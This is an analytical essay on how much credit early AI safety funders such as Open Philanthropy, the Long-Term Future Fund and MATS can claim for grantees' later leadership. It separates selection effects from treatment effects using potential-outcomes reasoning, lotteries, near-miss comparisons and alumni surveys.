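# Selection effects in crediting early funding for later AI safety leadership

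## What do early funders get credit for?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career review by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people worked on it full-time in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. A small number of philanthropic funders paid for the training and first research of many people in the early group, some of whom now lead organisations or programmes in the field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes two of them. Marius Hobbhahn, who received a personal grant in 2022, heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Ryan Kidd took part in the pilot of a training programme called MATS and has co-led MATS since late 2022.

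Funders count careers like these as a return on their money. But they chose these people for their promise, so it is hard to tell how much the funding contributed.

"Early funding" means grants, stipends and paid training for AI safety work before 30 November 2022, whether the money went to a person or to an organisation that trained or employed them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on that date, and AI soon became a matter of public concern.

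### Who paid before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston-based nonprofit, ran the first sizeable grant programme. In January 2015 it published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk responded by pledging $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that the first round, that July, selected 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants to receive about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of that. The subjects included autonomous weapons and AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, and one award went to a new Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy.

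Open Philanthropy became the field's largest funder, with most of its money coming from the foundation Good Ventures. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its AI Fellowship, which supported doctoral students in machine learning, is the easiest of its early programmes to follow because Open Philanthropy published the cost and membership of every class. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) lists four criteria: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term impact of AI a central focus of research. The figures below also draw on the 2020 and 2021 announcements and on *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022).

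| Class | Approximate sum over five years | Fellows | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1,245,000 | 7 | more than 180 |
| 2019 | $2,325,000 | 8 | no figure |
| 2020 | $2,300,000 | 10 | more than 380 |
| 2021 | $1,000,000 | 4 | 397 |
| 2022 | $1,840,000 | 11 | no figure |

That comes to about $8.7 million for 40 people. In 2021 roughly one applicant in a hundred got a place.

The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a smaller scale and took more chances on individuals. It pooled donations, largely from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) describes one round in which thirteen recipients shared $415,697. One got $10,000 to study machine learning, another got $23,000 to spend a year improving technical skills, and $41,000 went to AI Safety Camp, a research retreat for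 beginners. The fund spent $1.4 million in 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists 27 grants worth $1,650,795, including $250,000 for a single doctorate. Not all of this was for AI, since the fund also backed work on pandemics and other dangers. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report 327 grants and $12.16 million paid out between January 2022 and April 2023, a period ending five months after ChatGPT's release. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* says the fund's parent organisation replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* dates to August 2026.

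MATS, short for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students and pairs newcomers with experienced researchers who supervise their projects. Open Philanthropy funded it from early on, giving $195,000 in November 2021 (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*) and $1,008,127 in April 2022 for a second cohort (Open Philanthropy, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*). According to MATS, the summer 2022 programme was the first at full scale, with 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. A further $2,047,268 for the third cohort came in the month ChatGPT was released (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars*, 2022). Some people therefore received support both before and after the release. Hobbhahn, for example,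 received a personal grant before it and attended MATS in early 2023.

More than one funder can claim the same career, so adding up funders' separate lists of successes would count some people two or three times. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute split the cost of five of the eleven fellows in the 2022 class. Two members of that class were studying with David Krueger at Cambridge. A year earlier, the Long-Term Future Fund had backed Krueger's new research group with up to $200,000. The same fund had given $35,000 to John Wentworth, the independent researcher who mentored Kidd at MATS.

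The early sums are very small by current standards. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed about forty times the cost of all five fellowship classes. If the early money did produce a good share of the field's leaders, it did so at a very low cost.

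### The claim and its rival

Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues in a post that past "capacity-building" had "large and predictable effects" on people who work in AI safety now. Capacity-building means recruiting and training people to work on AI risk, as opposed to doing the research or policy work oneself. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) counts scholarships and career-transition grants among philanthropy's "wins" because recipients went on to start research organisations and contribute to leading research agendas. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to the rise of language models, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruiting and training.

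The strongest version of the case is about timing. Before 2022, only a handful of places offered work on AI risk. A grant or fellowship let someone spend a year or more learning the subject, producing research and meeting others who did the same. Career advisers call the result career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that help people get later jobs. After ChatGPT appeared, governments, companies and donors began to look for people who understood the dangers. The few who had already spent years on the subject could take senior posts at once and train newcomers. On this account, money spent in 2019 gave people experience by the time it was needed, which the same money could not have done in 2023. Coefficient Giving reasons in the same way about its current grants to organisations, which need time to hire and plan and so gain more from money now than from money in two years.

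The story is plausible, and the people who tell it have seen many of these careers up close. They also have a stake in it. Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund from 2021 and is partly assessing grants that Bergal helped make, and 80,000 Hours does fieldbuilding itself.

The rival claim is that funders picked people who would have led anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) raises the same problem for training programmes. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Those who get in are typically able and already interested in the subject, so a programme that later finds them in good jobs may be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect".

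What the funders wrote at the time lends the sceptics some support. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, supported the $23,000 grant in 2019 partly because the applicant had done well in mathematics olympiads, which Habryka considered among the best available predictors of success on the core problems of AI safety. That is a sensible way to choose grantees, but it is also a reason to expect them to do well with or without the grant. The first class of Open Philanthropy fellows likewise included two people who had shown promise before the fellowship. Noam Brown had built the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison was a founding member of the project behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

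Adam Gleave, another manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, went further in 2021. Gleave expected that the fund's grants for doctorates had mostly let people start a PhD sooner and had rarely changed their long-run path. Gleave was recommending such grants in the same document, which makes the admission more credible. But it covers only doctorates, for which strong candidates can usually turn to universities, governments or a supervisor's research budget. Grants for a year of independent research may have mattered more, because that work has fewer obvious sponsors.

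Gleave also saw that selection can work against a funder. If the best doctoral candidates find money elsewhere, a small fund's applicants will disproportionately be people other funders have rejected. Such a fund could help its grantees a great deal and still have an unimpressive list of alumni. So the sceptics are right that a list of successful grantees proves little, but such lists do not always overstate the funder's contribution.

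### Three kinds of credit

The two camps disagree about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person, post or field without the funding. Nobody can observe it directly. The treatment effect is the part of grantees' success that the funding caused. The selection effect is the part that comes from who applied and whom the funder chose. A count of successful grantees mixes the two.

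How much hangs on the counterfactual is clear from a calculation that 80,000 Hours makes for BlueDot Impact, which has run courses on AI safety since 2021. Nearly 1,000 of its former students now have full-time jobs in the field. If the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join, the review reasons, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The count of students is a fact, at least in principle. The 10% is a supposition. Put in 1% and the credit falls to 10 careers; put in 50% and it rises to 500. (Many of these students came after ChatGPT, but the reasoning is the same for earlier ones.)

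Safety leadership here means heading or founding a safety team, a research organisation, a government institute or a major research agenda. This is narrower than the measure most programmes use, which counts anyone who works in the field. By this definition, the head of a company's safety team is a leader, while a new researcher on that team has only entered the field.

Funders can claim credit for a person's entry into AI safety, for that person's rise to a leading post, or for the existence of the post itself. Published claims don't always keep these separate. MATS reports, and Coefficient Giving repeats, that 80% of MATS alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, which is a claim about entry. Coefficient Giving's remark about grantees who launched research organisations concerns the existence of posts. Neither addresses whether a funded person rose higher than they would have without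 the money.

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer could not have filled the role with someone equally good. Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly tries to speed people into AI safety careers and deliberately selects the strongest applicants for that purpose. That aim is reasonable and speed has value, but helping someone start a career a year early achieves less than helping someone start a career they would never otherwise have had.

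An invented career shows how much the answers can differ. Marta finishes a master's degree in statistics in 2021. She is vaguely worried about AI and has a job offer from a bank. A fund gives her $40,000 for a year of independent research, and she turns down the bank and writes two good papers on testing language models for dangerous abilities. In 2024 a government opens an institute for AI testing and puts her in charge of evaluations.

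Suppose that without the grant Marta would have gone to the bank, used ChatGPT, grown alarmed and moved into AI safety in 2023. Then the grant brought her into the field only about two years early. It is still the reason she got the leading post, because without it she would have joined the institute as a junior researcher, with one year's experience and no papers. But the government created that post for its own reasons and would have appointed somebody else to it, perhaps somebody nearly as good.

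The last answer would be the opposite if Marta had spent her grant year founding a testing organisation that nobody else was planning to start. Her post, and every other job there, would then exist because of the $40,000, though the grant would still have brought her into the field only two years sooner than she would have come anyway.

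## How can choosing future leaders be mistaken for making them?

Marta's case is easy to judge because she is invented, and her story shows both what happens if she takes the $40,000 and what happens if she goes to the bank. For a real grantee, we can observe only one of these outcomes.

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each applicant has two, one with the grant and one without it, and the effect of the grant on that person is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect, however much data they collect about that person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this problem its usual name, the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Cunningham, in the textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, contrasts the missing outcome, which never happened, with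 lost car keys, which still exist somewhere.

As Holland explains, researchers can estimate the average effect of funding over many people instead of its effect on one person. To do this, they need a comparison group whose results approximate what the grantees would have done without funding. Rejected applicants are the obvious candidates, but the funder had reasons for rejecting them, so their prospects may have differed from the grantees' even without funding.

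### Splitting the gap

Suppose 100 people apply to a fund for grants to start work on AI safety, and 20 receive them. Some years later, 10 of the 20 grantees are leaders in the field, and so are 8 of the 80 people the fund turned down. That is 50% of the grantees against 10% of the rest, a gap of 40 percentage points that would make the fund look very effective.

To work out how much of the gap the grants caused, we would need to know how many of the 20 grantees would have become leaders without the money, and nobody knows that. Suppose 7 would have, or 35%. Then the grants raised the grantees' rate from 35% to 50%, an effect of 15 points, or 3 extra leaders. The other 25 points of the gap, from 10% to 35%, would have existed even if the fund had picked the same 20 people and given them nothing.

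The same split works for any numbers. Write Y1 for a person's outcome with the grant and Y0 for the outcome without it. The gap that anyone can observe is:

observed gap = (average Y1 of the funded) − (average Y0 of the unfunded)

Now subtract the average Y0 of the funded and add it straight back. The total stays the same, but it falls into two parts:

treatment effect = (average Y1 of the funded) − (average Y0 of the funded)

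selection effect = (average Y0 of the funded) − (average Y0 of the unfunded)

So the observed gap always equals the treatment effect plus the selection effect; in the example, 40 = 15 + 25. This is true by arithmetic, whatever theory of careers one holds. Both effects are calculated from the average Y0 of the funded, which nobody can observe.

Selection can also make something useful look harmful. Angrist and Pischke, in *The Experimental Ideal*, derive the same identity with hospitals as their example. In a 2005 American health survey, people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, compared with 2.07 for the roughly 90,000 who had not. This is probably because people who go to hospital are less healthy to begin with, rather than because hospitals make them ill. That would make the selection effect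 negative and large enough to hide any good the treatment did. When funders choose promising people, the selection effect should run the other way and make the funding look more effective than it is.

How much this overstates the funders' effect depends on the unobserved number, which is 7 in the invented fund. The table changes only that number and keeps everything observable about the fund the same.

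| Grantees who would have led unfunded | Leaders added by the grants | Treatment effect (points) | Selection effect (points) | Observed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 10 | 50 | −10 | 40 |
| 2 of 20 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 7 of 20 | 3 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 10 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 12 of 20 | −2 | −10 | 50 | 40 |

Every CV, job title and alumni page would be identical in all five cases. If none of the grantees would have led unfunded, the fund picked people with worse prospects than those it rejected. Gleave feared roughly this for a small fund whose best doctoral applicants find money elsewhere. If 12 would have led, the field lost two leaders because of the grants, perhaps because a year of solitary research kept people out of a strong laboratory. Neither extreme seems likely for a fund that selects on promise. But if the number is between 2 and 10, the treatment effect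 could be anything from the whole gap to zero, and the public record doesn't show which.

The phrase "without the grant" is also ambiguous. Holland points out that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative, and here there are at least two, no grant from this fund and no early funding from anyone. Suppose 5 of the 7 who would have led anyway could have done so only with money from another early funder. Then this fund added 3 leaders, but early funding as a whole added 8 of the 10, since only 2 would have led without any. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024), written for the British research funder UKRI, lists as one of the standing difficulties of such evaluations that the same researchers receive several kinds of support over time, and evaluators struggle to tell the effects apart.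 Since AI safety's early funders often backed the same people, a finding that one fund made little difference would not show that early funding as a whole made little difference.

### Looking back from today's leaders

Most accounts of what early funding achieved begin with people who did well and trace how they got started. In the invented case, 10 of the 18 leaders (56%) once had a grant from the fund, while only 20% of applicants got one. That difference can make the grants seem to have mattered a great deal.

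But 10 of the 18 leaders (56%) had grants in every row of the table, including the row where the grants had no effect. The fund needs to know how much more often its grantees became leaders than they would have without funding, and the 56% doesn't measure that. Interviewing all 18 leaders about their early careers would not change the 56%, and the fund would still learn nothing about the 82 applicants who did not become leaders.

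Ten of those 82 were grantees, who perhaps went back to software jobs or found that research did not suit them. Nobody who starts from today's leaders will come across them. This matters more the more grants a fund makes. Suppose the fund had made 200 grants and 10 grantees had become leaders, while 8 of 80 rejected applicants still became leaders. The success rate would then have been 5% for grantees and 10% for rejected applicants. Anyone working backwards from the 18 leaders would still find that 10 of them had grants.

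Holland recommends measuring the effects of causes instead of searching for the causes of effects. A good comparison could show what a group of 20 grants did, but there are too many true answers to why one person became a leader. A leader may have needed a grant, a patient supervisor and a friend who sent the right paper at the right time, and might have done something else entirely if any of them had been missing, so each could be credited with the whole career.

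Looking back still sets a rough upper limit on the fund's effect, since the fund cannot have directly produced more than the 10 leaders it paid. It can also reveal cases in which the money plainly arrived at a turning point, such as a grantee who had already signed a contract for other work. But it cannot show the rate at which grants produce leaders, which funders need to know to decide whether to make the next 20 grants.

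### Acceleration and replacement

Suppose someone established that 3 of the 10 leaders would not be leading today without their grants. Those three could truthfully say that the money got them where they are, but the difference the grants made could still be much smaller than three careers' worth of work.

One reason is acceleration, where a grant brings forward a career that would have happened later without it. Whether the grant counts as having "caused" the career then depends on when the count is made. If three grantees would have reached the same posts two years later by another route, a survey today would find three extra leaders, but a survey in two years would find none. The grants added 3 × 2 = 6 years of leadership. If each grantee leads for 20 years, a fund that claims their full careers is claiming 60 years, ten times what the grants added.

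Acceleration may still be worth funding. Six more years of leadership may be well worth a few stipends, particularly if those years come when a field is small and its norms are still forming. But the claim then rests on the value of those years, and a fund that makes it should say how many years it thinks it gained.

The other reason is replacement, meaning that someone else would have done the job about as well if the funded person had not been there. Suppose each of the three posts would have existed anyway, and the runner-up would have done the work 90% as well. The grants then added a tenth of a leader's work in each post. Over the two years gained, the fund, which started with a list of ten leaders, added 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.6 years of one leader's work.

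This last sum probably understates the funding's effect, because it leaves out what the runner-up does next. Someone who loses a leading post to a grantee may take another job in the field and do it better than the person who would otherwise have had it, who may in turn move to another job. If good people are scarce, the field keeps most of the benefit of adding one, though perhaps in a different post. But if the runner-up leaves for another industry, the field has only swapped one person for another. How much to discount for replacement therefore depends on how many able people were waiting, which can vary by type of post.

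Grantees' recollections don't reflect either discount. Someone whose career began two years early, in a post that another person would have filled nearly as well, can honestly give the same account as someone without whom the work would never have happened.

### The better the choice, the weaker the proof

Funders are right to take pride in choosing well, but good choices can make their grants look more effective than they are. The same invented applicants can show this. If 7 of the funded and 8 of the unfunded would have become leaders without any money, then 15 of the original 100 applicants didn't need a grant to become leaders. The example keeps those 15 people fixed and assumes that giving out 20 grants always adds exactly 3 leaders, whoever receives them.

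A fund that chose its 20 grantees at random would, on average, pick 3 of the 15 people who would lead without a grant. The grants would add 3 more leaders, so 6 of the 20 grantees (30%) would lead, compared with 12 of the 80 others (15%). The grants would account for the entire 15-point gap.

A fund that could perfectly identify future leaders would pick all 15 people who would lead without a grant. Then 18 of its 20 grantees would become leaders, and none of the people it didn't fund would. The gap between the two groups would be 90 percentage points, but the grants would still have raised the grantees' chance of leading by 15 points.

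As a fund gets better at spotting future leaders, its list of alumni grows more impressive, but each person's success becomes weaker evidence that the funding helped. If a fund could identify future leaders perfectly, we should expect all its grantees to become leaders, but we should also expect that they would have done so without the grant. Funders often cite a low acceptance rate as a sign of quality, but it is also a warning that selection may explain much of their alumni's success.

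A fund could instead try to pick the people its money would help most, who may be quite different from the most promising applicants. Angrist, Autor and Pallais (2022), in *Marginal Effects of Merit Aid for Low-Income Students*, studied college scholarships in Nebraska. Among students aiming for four-year colleges, awards raised the share completing a bachelor's degree by about 8 percentage points, with the gains concentrated among applicants who would otherwise have been unlikely to pursue a four-year programme. AI safety funders may still have been right to fund the strongest applicants, since an outstanding researcher who starts a year sooner may add more than a middling one who would otherwise never have started. But a funder that scores applicants only on promise, and not on need, can't tell how much it is helping.

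Choosing on need also distorts the record, often in the other direction. Cunningham imagines a "Perfect Doctor" who knows how long every patient would live with and without a ventilator, and who gives one only to patients who would live longer with it. In a simulation of 100,000 patients, the ventilators add an average of 4.73 years to the lives of the people who get them. Yet the ventilated patients outlive the others by only 0.24 years on average, because they were much sicker at the start. A "Bad Doctor" then sees the same patients and ventilates the first 50,000 to arrive, which adds an average of only about 0.59 years to their lives. But the raw gap between the two groups is 0.56 years, close to the true average benefit, because the order in which patients arrived was unrelated to their prospects.

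### Lotteries and near misses

The Bad Doctor's method is effectively a lottery, which separates selection from effect. If chance alone decides who gets the money, winners and losers would, on average, have done equally well without it. The selection effect then drops out of the identity, and the remaining gap is the treatment effect. On average, chance balances qualities that nobody measured, such as stubbornness or a long-standing worry about AI, as well as grades and publications. GiveWell (2010), which evaluates charities, describes comparing people who won a place in a programme with those who were "lotteried out", and regards randomisation as the most reliable protection against selection bias.

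Private funders can assign awards at random. The Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, which funded the Nebraska scholarships, worked with Angrist and colleagues to do this for thousands of students. Random assignment is rare in research funding. Frontier Economics searched for evaluations of research and innovation programmes with randomisation built in, and found one.

The usual objection to a lottery is that it turns away people whom the funder believes to be the best. A fund can avoid most of that by giving grants to its 10 clear favourites outright and drawing the other 10 places from the next 30 applicants, but it then learns nothing about how the grants affected the favourites. Small sample sizes are a harder problem to solve. With 20 winners and 20 losers, a result of 10 leaders against 7 could easily be luck. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a true difference between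 50% and 35%, a study needs roughly 170 people in each group. Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship had 40 fellows across all five of its classes. A lottery also has to take place when the grants are made, so it is too late to hold one for the applicants of 2019.

If a funder kept its scores, it can later compare the people it funded who were just above the cutoff with near misses, the applicants who fell just below it and so closely resemble them. Suppose a fund scores applications out of 100 and funds everyone who gets 80 or more. Of the people who scored 80 to 82, 40% become leaders, compared with 30% of those who scored 77 to 79. The fund can't credit its grants with the whole difference of 10 percentage points, because the two groups' average scores differ by 3 and people with higher scores tend to do a little better even without a grant. If each extra point on the score goes with one more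 percentage point of leaders on both sides of the cutoff, then 3 of the 10 percentage points reflect that tendency and the other 7 are the estimated effect of the grant.

Regression discontinuity is the formal version of this. The researcher plots outcomes against scores, fits separate lines to the applicants below and above the cut-off, extends both to the cut-off, and measures the jump between them. Frontier Economics uses a five-point scale for how securely a method identifies cause and effect, on which randomised trials get 5 and regression discontinuity gets 4. Pairing grantees with similar-looking people and comparing how the two groups change over time gets 3, because it cannot easily account for unrecorded influences. In AI safety, one such influence is surely how much a person already cared about the subject.

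The method assumes that applicants just above and just below the cut-off are alike in every relevant way except the grant. That is believable when scores are noisy, since a reviewer who gave an application 79 might have given it 81 on another day. It is not believable if a fund manager raises an applicant's score from 78 to a cut-off of 80 because they expect that person to do well. The group just above the cut-off then includes people chosen for their promise. The fund must also have stuck to its cut-off, and enough applicants must have scored close to it. The method can't be used for a fund whose managers debated each case and never recorded scores.

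Even a flawless study of this kind measures the effect only at the threshold. In a class of 20, it might compare the people ranked 16th to 20th with those ranked 21st to 25th, leaving out the applicant ranked first. That is a serious gap if a few exceptional grantees account for most of what a programme achieves, and Frontier Economics notes that research funding often produces many failures and a small number of great successes. It is hard to say whether the study would overstate or understate the programme's overall effect. The top applicant had the most chances to find money elsewhere and so may have needed the grant least, but may also have made the most of it. A near-miss result is more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for a few more people than to one deciding whether the programme should exist.

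Researchers also have to follow every near miss, including those who left the field. Suppose 10 people just clear the funding line and 4 of them become leaders, while 10 just miss it and 2 of them do. The near misses did half as well as the grantees. But if rejection drives 6 of the near misses out of AI safety and a researcher looks only at the 4 who stayed, half of that group became leaders, compared with 40% of the grantees, and rejection appears to have helped. This comparison is biased because looking only at those who stayed selects the 4 most determined of the 10 near misses.

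Following people for long enough does at least show whether a grant sped up their careers. If after three years grantees are well ahead of applicants who narrowly missed funding, but the two groups are level after eight, the grant saved time. Sociologists and economists have made this comparison for research grants in several other fields, and Thomas-Walters has proposed one for AI safety training programmes.

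Replacement is harder to detect, because the grantee and the applicant who narrowly missed out may want the same job. Suppose two applicants score 80 and 79, and both hope to run the only institute of its kind. The first gets the grant, uses the year to publish, and becomes director. Otherwise, the second would have got the post. The comparison shows one leader above the funding cutoff and none below, the largest possible effect, even though the institute would have had a director either way.

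## What do funded people say would have happened without the support?

Most organisations in AI safety have asked people what made the difference to them, which is easier than planning a lottery or assembling the records for a near-miss study. Open Philanthropy ran two large surveys, and MATS and BlueDot Impact have each questioned their own alumni. The answers include details that CVs leave out, such as jobs people nearly took. But respondents can only estimate what would have happened without support, because nobody observed it.

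### Two surveys by a funder

Open Philanthropy ran the first survey between September and November 2020. It covered people doing or considering any work that Open Philanthropy's staff thought important for the long-run future, including biosecurity and building up effective altruism as well as AI safety. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each a $200 honorarium, and got 217 replies. That response rate, about 89%, is very high for a questionnaire that probably took around three hours, so refusals can't have distorted the results much.

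The choice of whom to invite matters more. Open Philanthropy invited people whose careers it and its advisers expected to do a great deal of good, and some of those advisers worked for organisations the survey asked about. Rose concedes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the result is mainly a collection of success stories. The survey provides very little information about people who started towards this work and gave up, or who might have started if something had gone differently.

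Respondents first listed the factors that had raised their expected impact on the world above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, then chose the four that had mattered most. Under the instructions, they did not have to consider when listing factors whether something else would have had the same effect, so a factor could be in someone's top four even if it was replaceable.

The 217 people named 867 top factors. Somewhat under half were clearly connected to effective altruism or related ideas, and the rest included supportive families and altruistic temperaments. Where people named a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or meeting place, organisations got roughly 40% of the credit, individuals 30%, writing 15% and local or online groups 10%.

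Respondents also rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places from a prepared list. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the measures that used this list, but only 13th or 15th on the unprompted ones. It advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking, because its staff could see who had written what and some respondents may have been thanking it for funding other items on the list. A list can also remind people of help they had forgotten, so the higher ranking isn't necessarily flattery. But in a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% contradicted themselves by naming one organisation, book or group among their top four factors, then choosing a different one over it once they saw the list. Some may have answered the easier question of whether they liked an organisation.

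The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including staff of AI companies and of research and policy organisations, and some promising people early in their careers. Here too, respondents were asked to name their four most important influences, without a list to choose from. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was funding. The table gives some of the individual answers.

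| Influence | Respondents naming it in their top four | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The 60% includes everyone who named at least one funded body, so someone who listed a parent, a novel, natural curiosity and a student club counts as much as someone who listed four funded programmes. If everyone gave four answers and nobody named more than one funded body, those bodies would make up only 15% of the answers. A list of influences also can't show what would have happened without them, although 80,000 Hours cites the survey to support its view that fieldbuilding drove much of the field's growth.

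Being influenced by a funded organisation is also different from receiving a grant. A student who went to a club's weekly discussions may never have received any money, and someone who named 80,000 Hours may have read its free website or had one call with an adviser. Some groups could have existed without a funder. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, arrived at Harvard before it had a formal AI safety team and joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss catastrophic risks. Only 14 respondents named Open Philanthropy itself, 6 named MATS, and 7 named the bootcamps run by Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley. People may not know who paid for what, so these low counts don't show that grants were unimportant. But much of the 60% concerns looser forms of influence than grants, stipends and paid training.

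Respondents also often mentioned books and blogs. Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander, who have all written on AI risk or on doing good, together drew 101 mentions, more than university groups did, though some respondents will have named more than one author. This somewhat supports the sceptics, because anyone can read a book without a fellowship. But the evidence is weak, since the same person may have needed a book to become worried and a grant to act on the worry.

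The 2020 survey answers mostly describe influences from 2015 to 2018, and the 2023 answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022. Bergal warns against treating the 2023 figures as current, partly because more people now come to AI safety directly instead of through effective altruism, as many once did. These are still the right years for judging money spent before ChatGPT. A bigger limitation is that neither survey was a survey of leaders, so the answers are mainly evidence of how people entered the field and offer little evidence of why some of them became leaders.

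### What alumni tell the programmes they attended

MATS asked its alumni about the counterfactual more directly, in a survey reported in its 2024 analysis. Of the 46% who responded, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Some of these alumni, including Hobbhahn, attended after ChatGPT's release, so the survey doesn't cover only early funding.

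MATS added together "possibly" and "probably", which are very different answers. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance that the paper would not have existed and "probably" means an 80% chance. Then MATS was responsible for about 16% of the papers if all of the 78% meant "possibly", and about 62% if they all meant "probably". The true figure is presumably somewhere between, which is a wide range even if every respondent judged their own case perfectly.

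MATS also asked about timing. One in ten respondents said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These answers are useful because they distinguish papers the programme sped up from papers that wouldn't exist without it, which most of the other surveys don't do. But they don't show how a delay would have affected a researcher's career. Someone whose first paper came out half a year later might have lost very little, or might have missed the job that the paper led to.

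More than half of the alumni did not answer. Alumni who have left AI safety for software jobs have less reason to fill in a form about AI safety careers than those who work in the field and recommend MATS to friends. So the respondents are probably more favourable to the programme than alumni as a whole, though it's hard to say by how much.

The most awkward figure for MATS is that 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. People willing to do months of unpaid research are unusually committed, and we would most expect them to find another way into the field. But their answer covers only the stipend. They would still have had a mentor, a cohort and an introduction to employers, all of which somebody had to pay for. The stipend may also have been decisive for the attendance of up to 70%, unless some of them would have accepted less. And people find it easier to say they would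 have worked for free after they have received the money and their careers have gone well.

BlueDot Impact relied less on memory to evaluate the second round of its AI alignment course, which it ran in 2022. It made offers to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. It estimated from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It later looked up what they were doing and added results from a January 2024 alumni survey. By then 123 of them were working on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

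Of those 105 people, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work on AI safety and had at least tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot claims only to have accelerated these careers and made them more effective, and gives no estimate of the time saved. The other 20 had either planned a different career or made no plans. BlueDot believes most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, although it counts all 20 in its conclusion.

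This is better evidence than a list of influences, because the applicants wrote down their intentions before anyone knew how things would turn out. It also supports a more modest claim, since twenty people are 16% of the 123 now in the field. If the course was responsible for all of them, it cost about £7,500 per career, which would still be very cheap.

Even 20 may be too high. BlueDot was judging its own course, and ChatGPT appeared between the applications and the follow-up. In 2022 BlueDot also did not know who was doing the reading, and most of the time it did not know who attended, so some of the 342 people who received offers may have barely taken part. If any of them are among the 20, the course can hardly have changed their careers. On the other hand, some of the 85 may have needed the course more than their forms suggest, because people applying to an AI safety course have an incentive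 to say they want to work on AI safety.

### Four people on how they got in

Bergal also asked individuals how they had come to their work and what had mattered most. Bergal says the selection of accounts is partly cherry-picked, so they can't establish what is typical, but they do show what people mean when they credit a programme with their career.

Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, comes closest to describing a life outside the field. Nanda came across AI risk at 14, through a Harry Potter fan fiction by Yudkowsky, and later spent time with the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to go into finance. In Nanda's second year of university, 80,000 Hours advised Nanda on a call to stop waiting for certainty, and made introductions to people in AI safety, some of whom Nanda already knew but had not got round to contacting. After graduating in 2020,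 Nanda nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead took a year of internships in AI safety and then a job at Anthropic. The pandemic contributed to this choice by making a planned master's degree look unappealing.

A chance meeting was the turning point for Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving. Nadeau had thought since high school that human-level AI was coming and that somebody should make it go well, but didn't know anyone was working on this. In 2022, while a student at Harvard, Nadeau went to a small retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area and talked to someone who offered a job teaching at Redwood's bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. Nadeau had planned to stay in the area for three days but stayed for six weeks, then got an internship and eventually the job at Open Philanthropy. Nadeau calls the retreat "extremely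 random" and says it greatly accelerated things, but uses the word "counterfactual" only about meeting Harvard's AI safety community in the first place.

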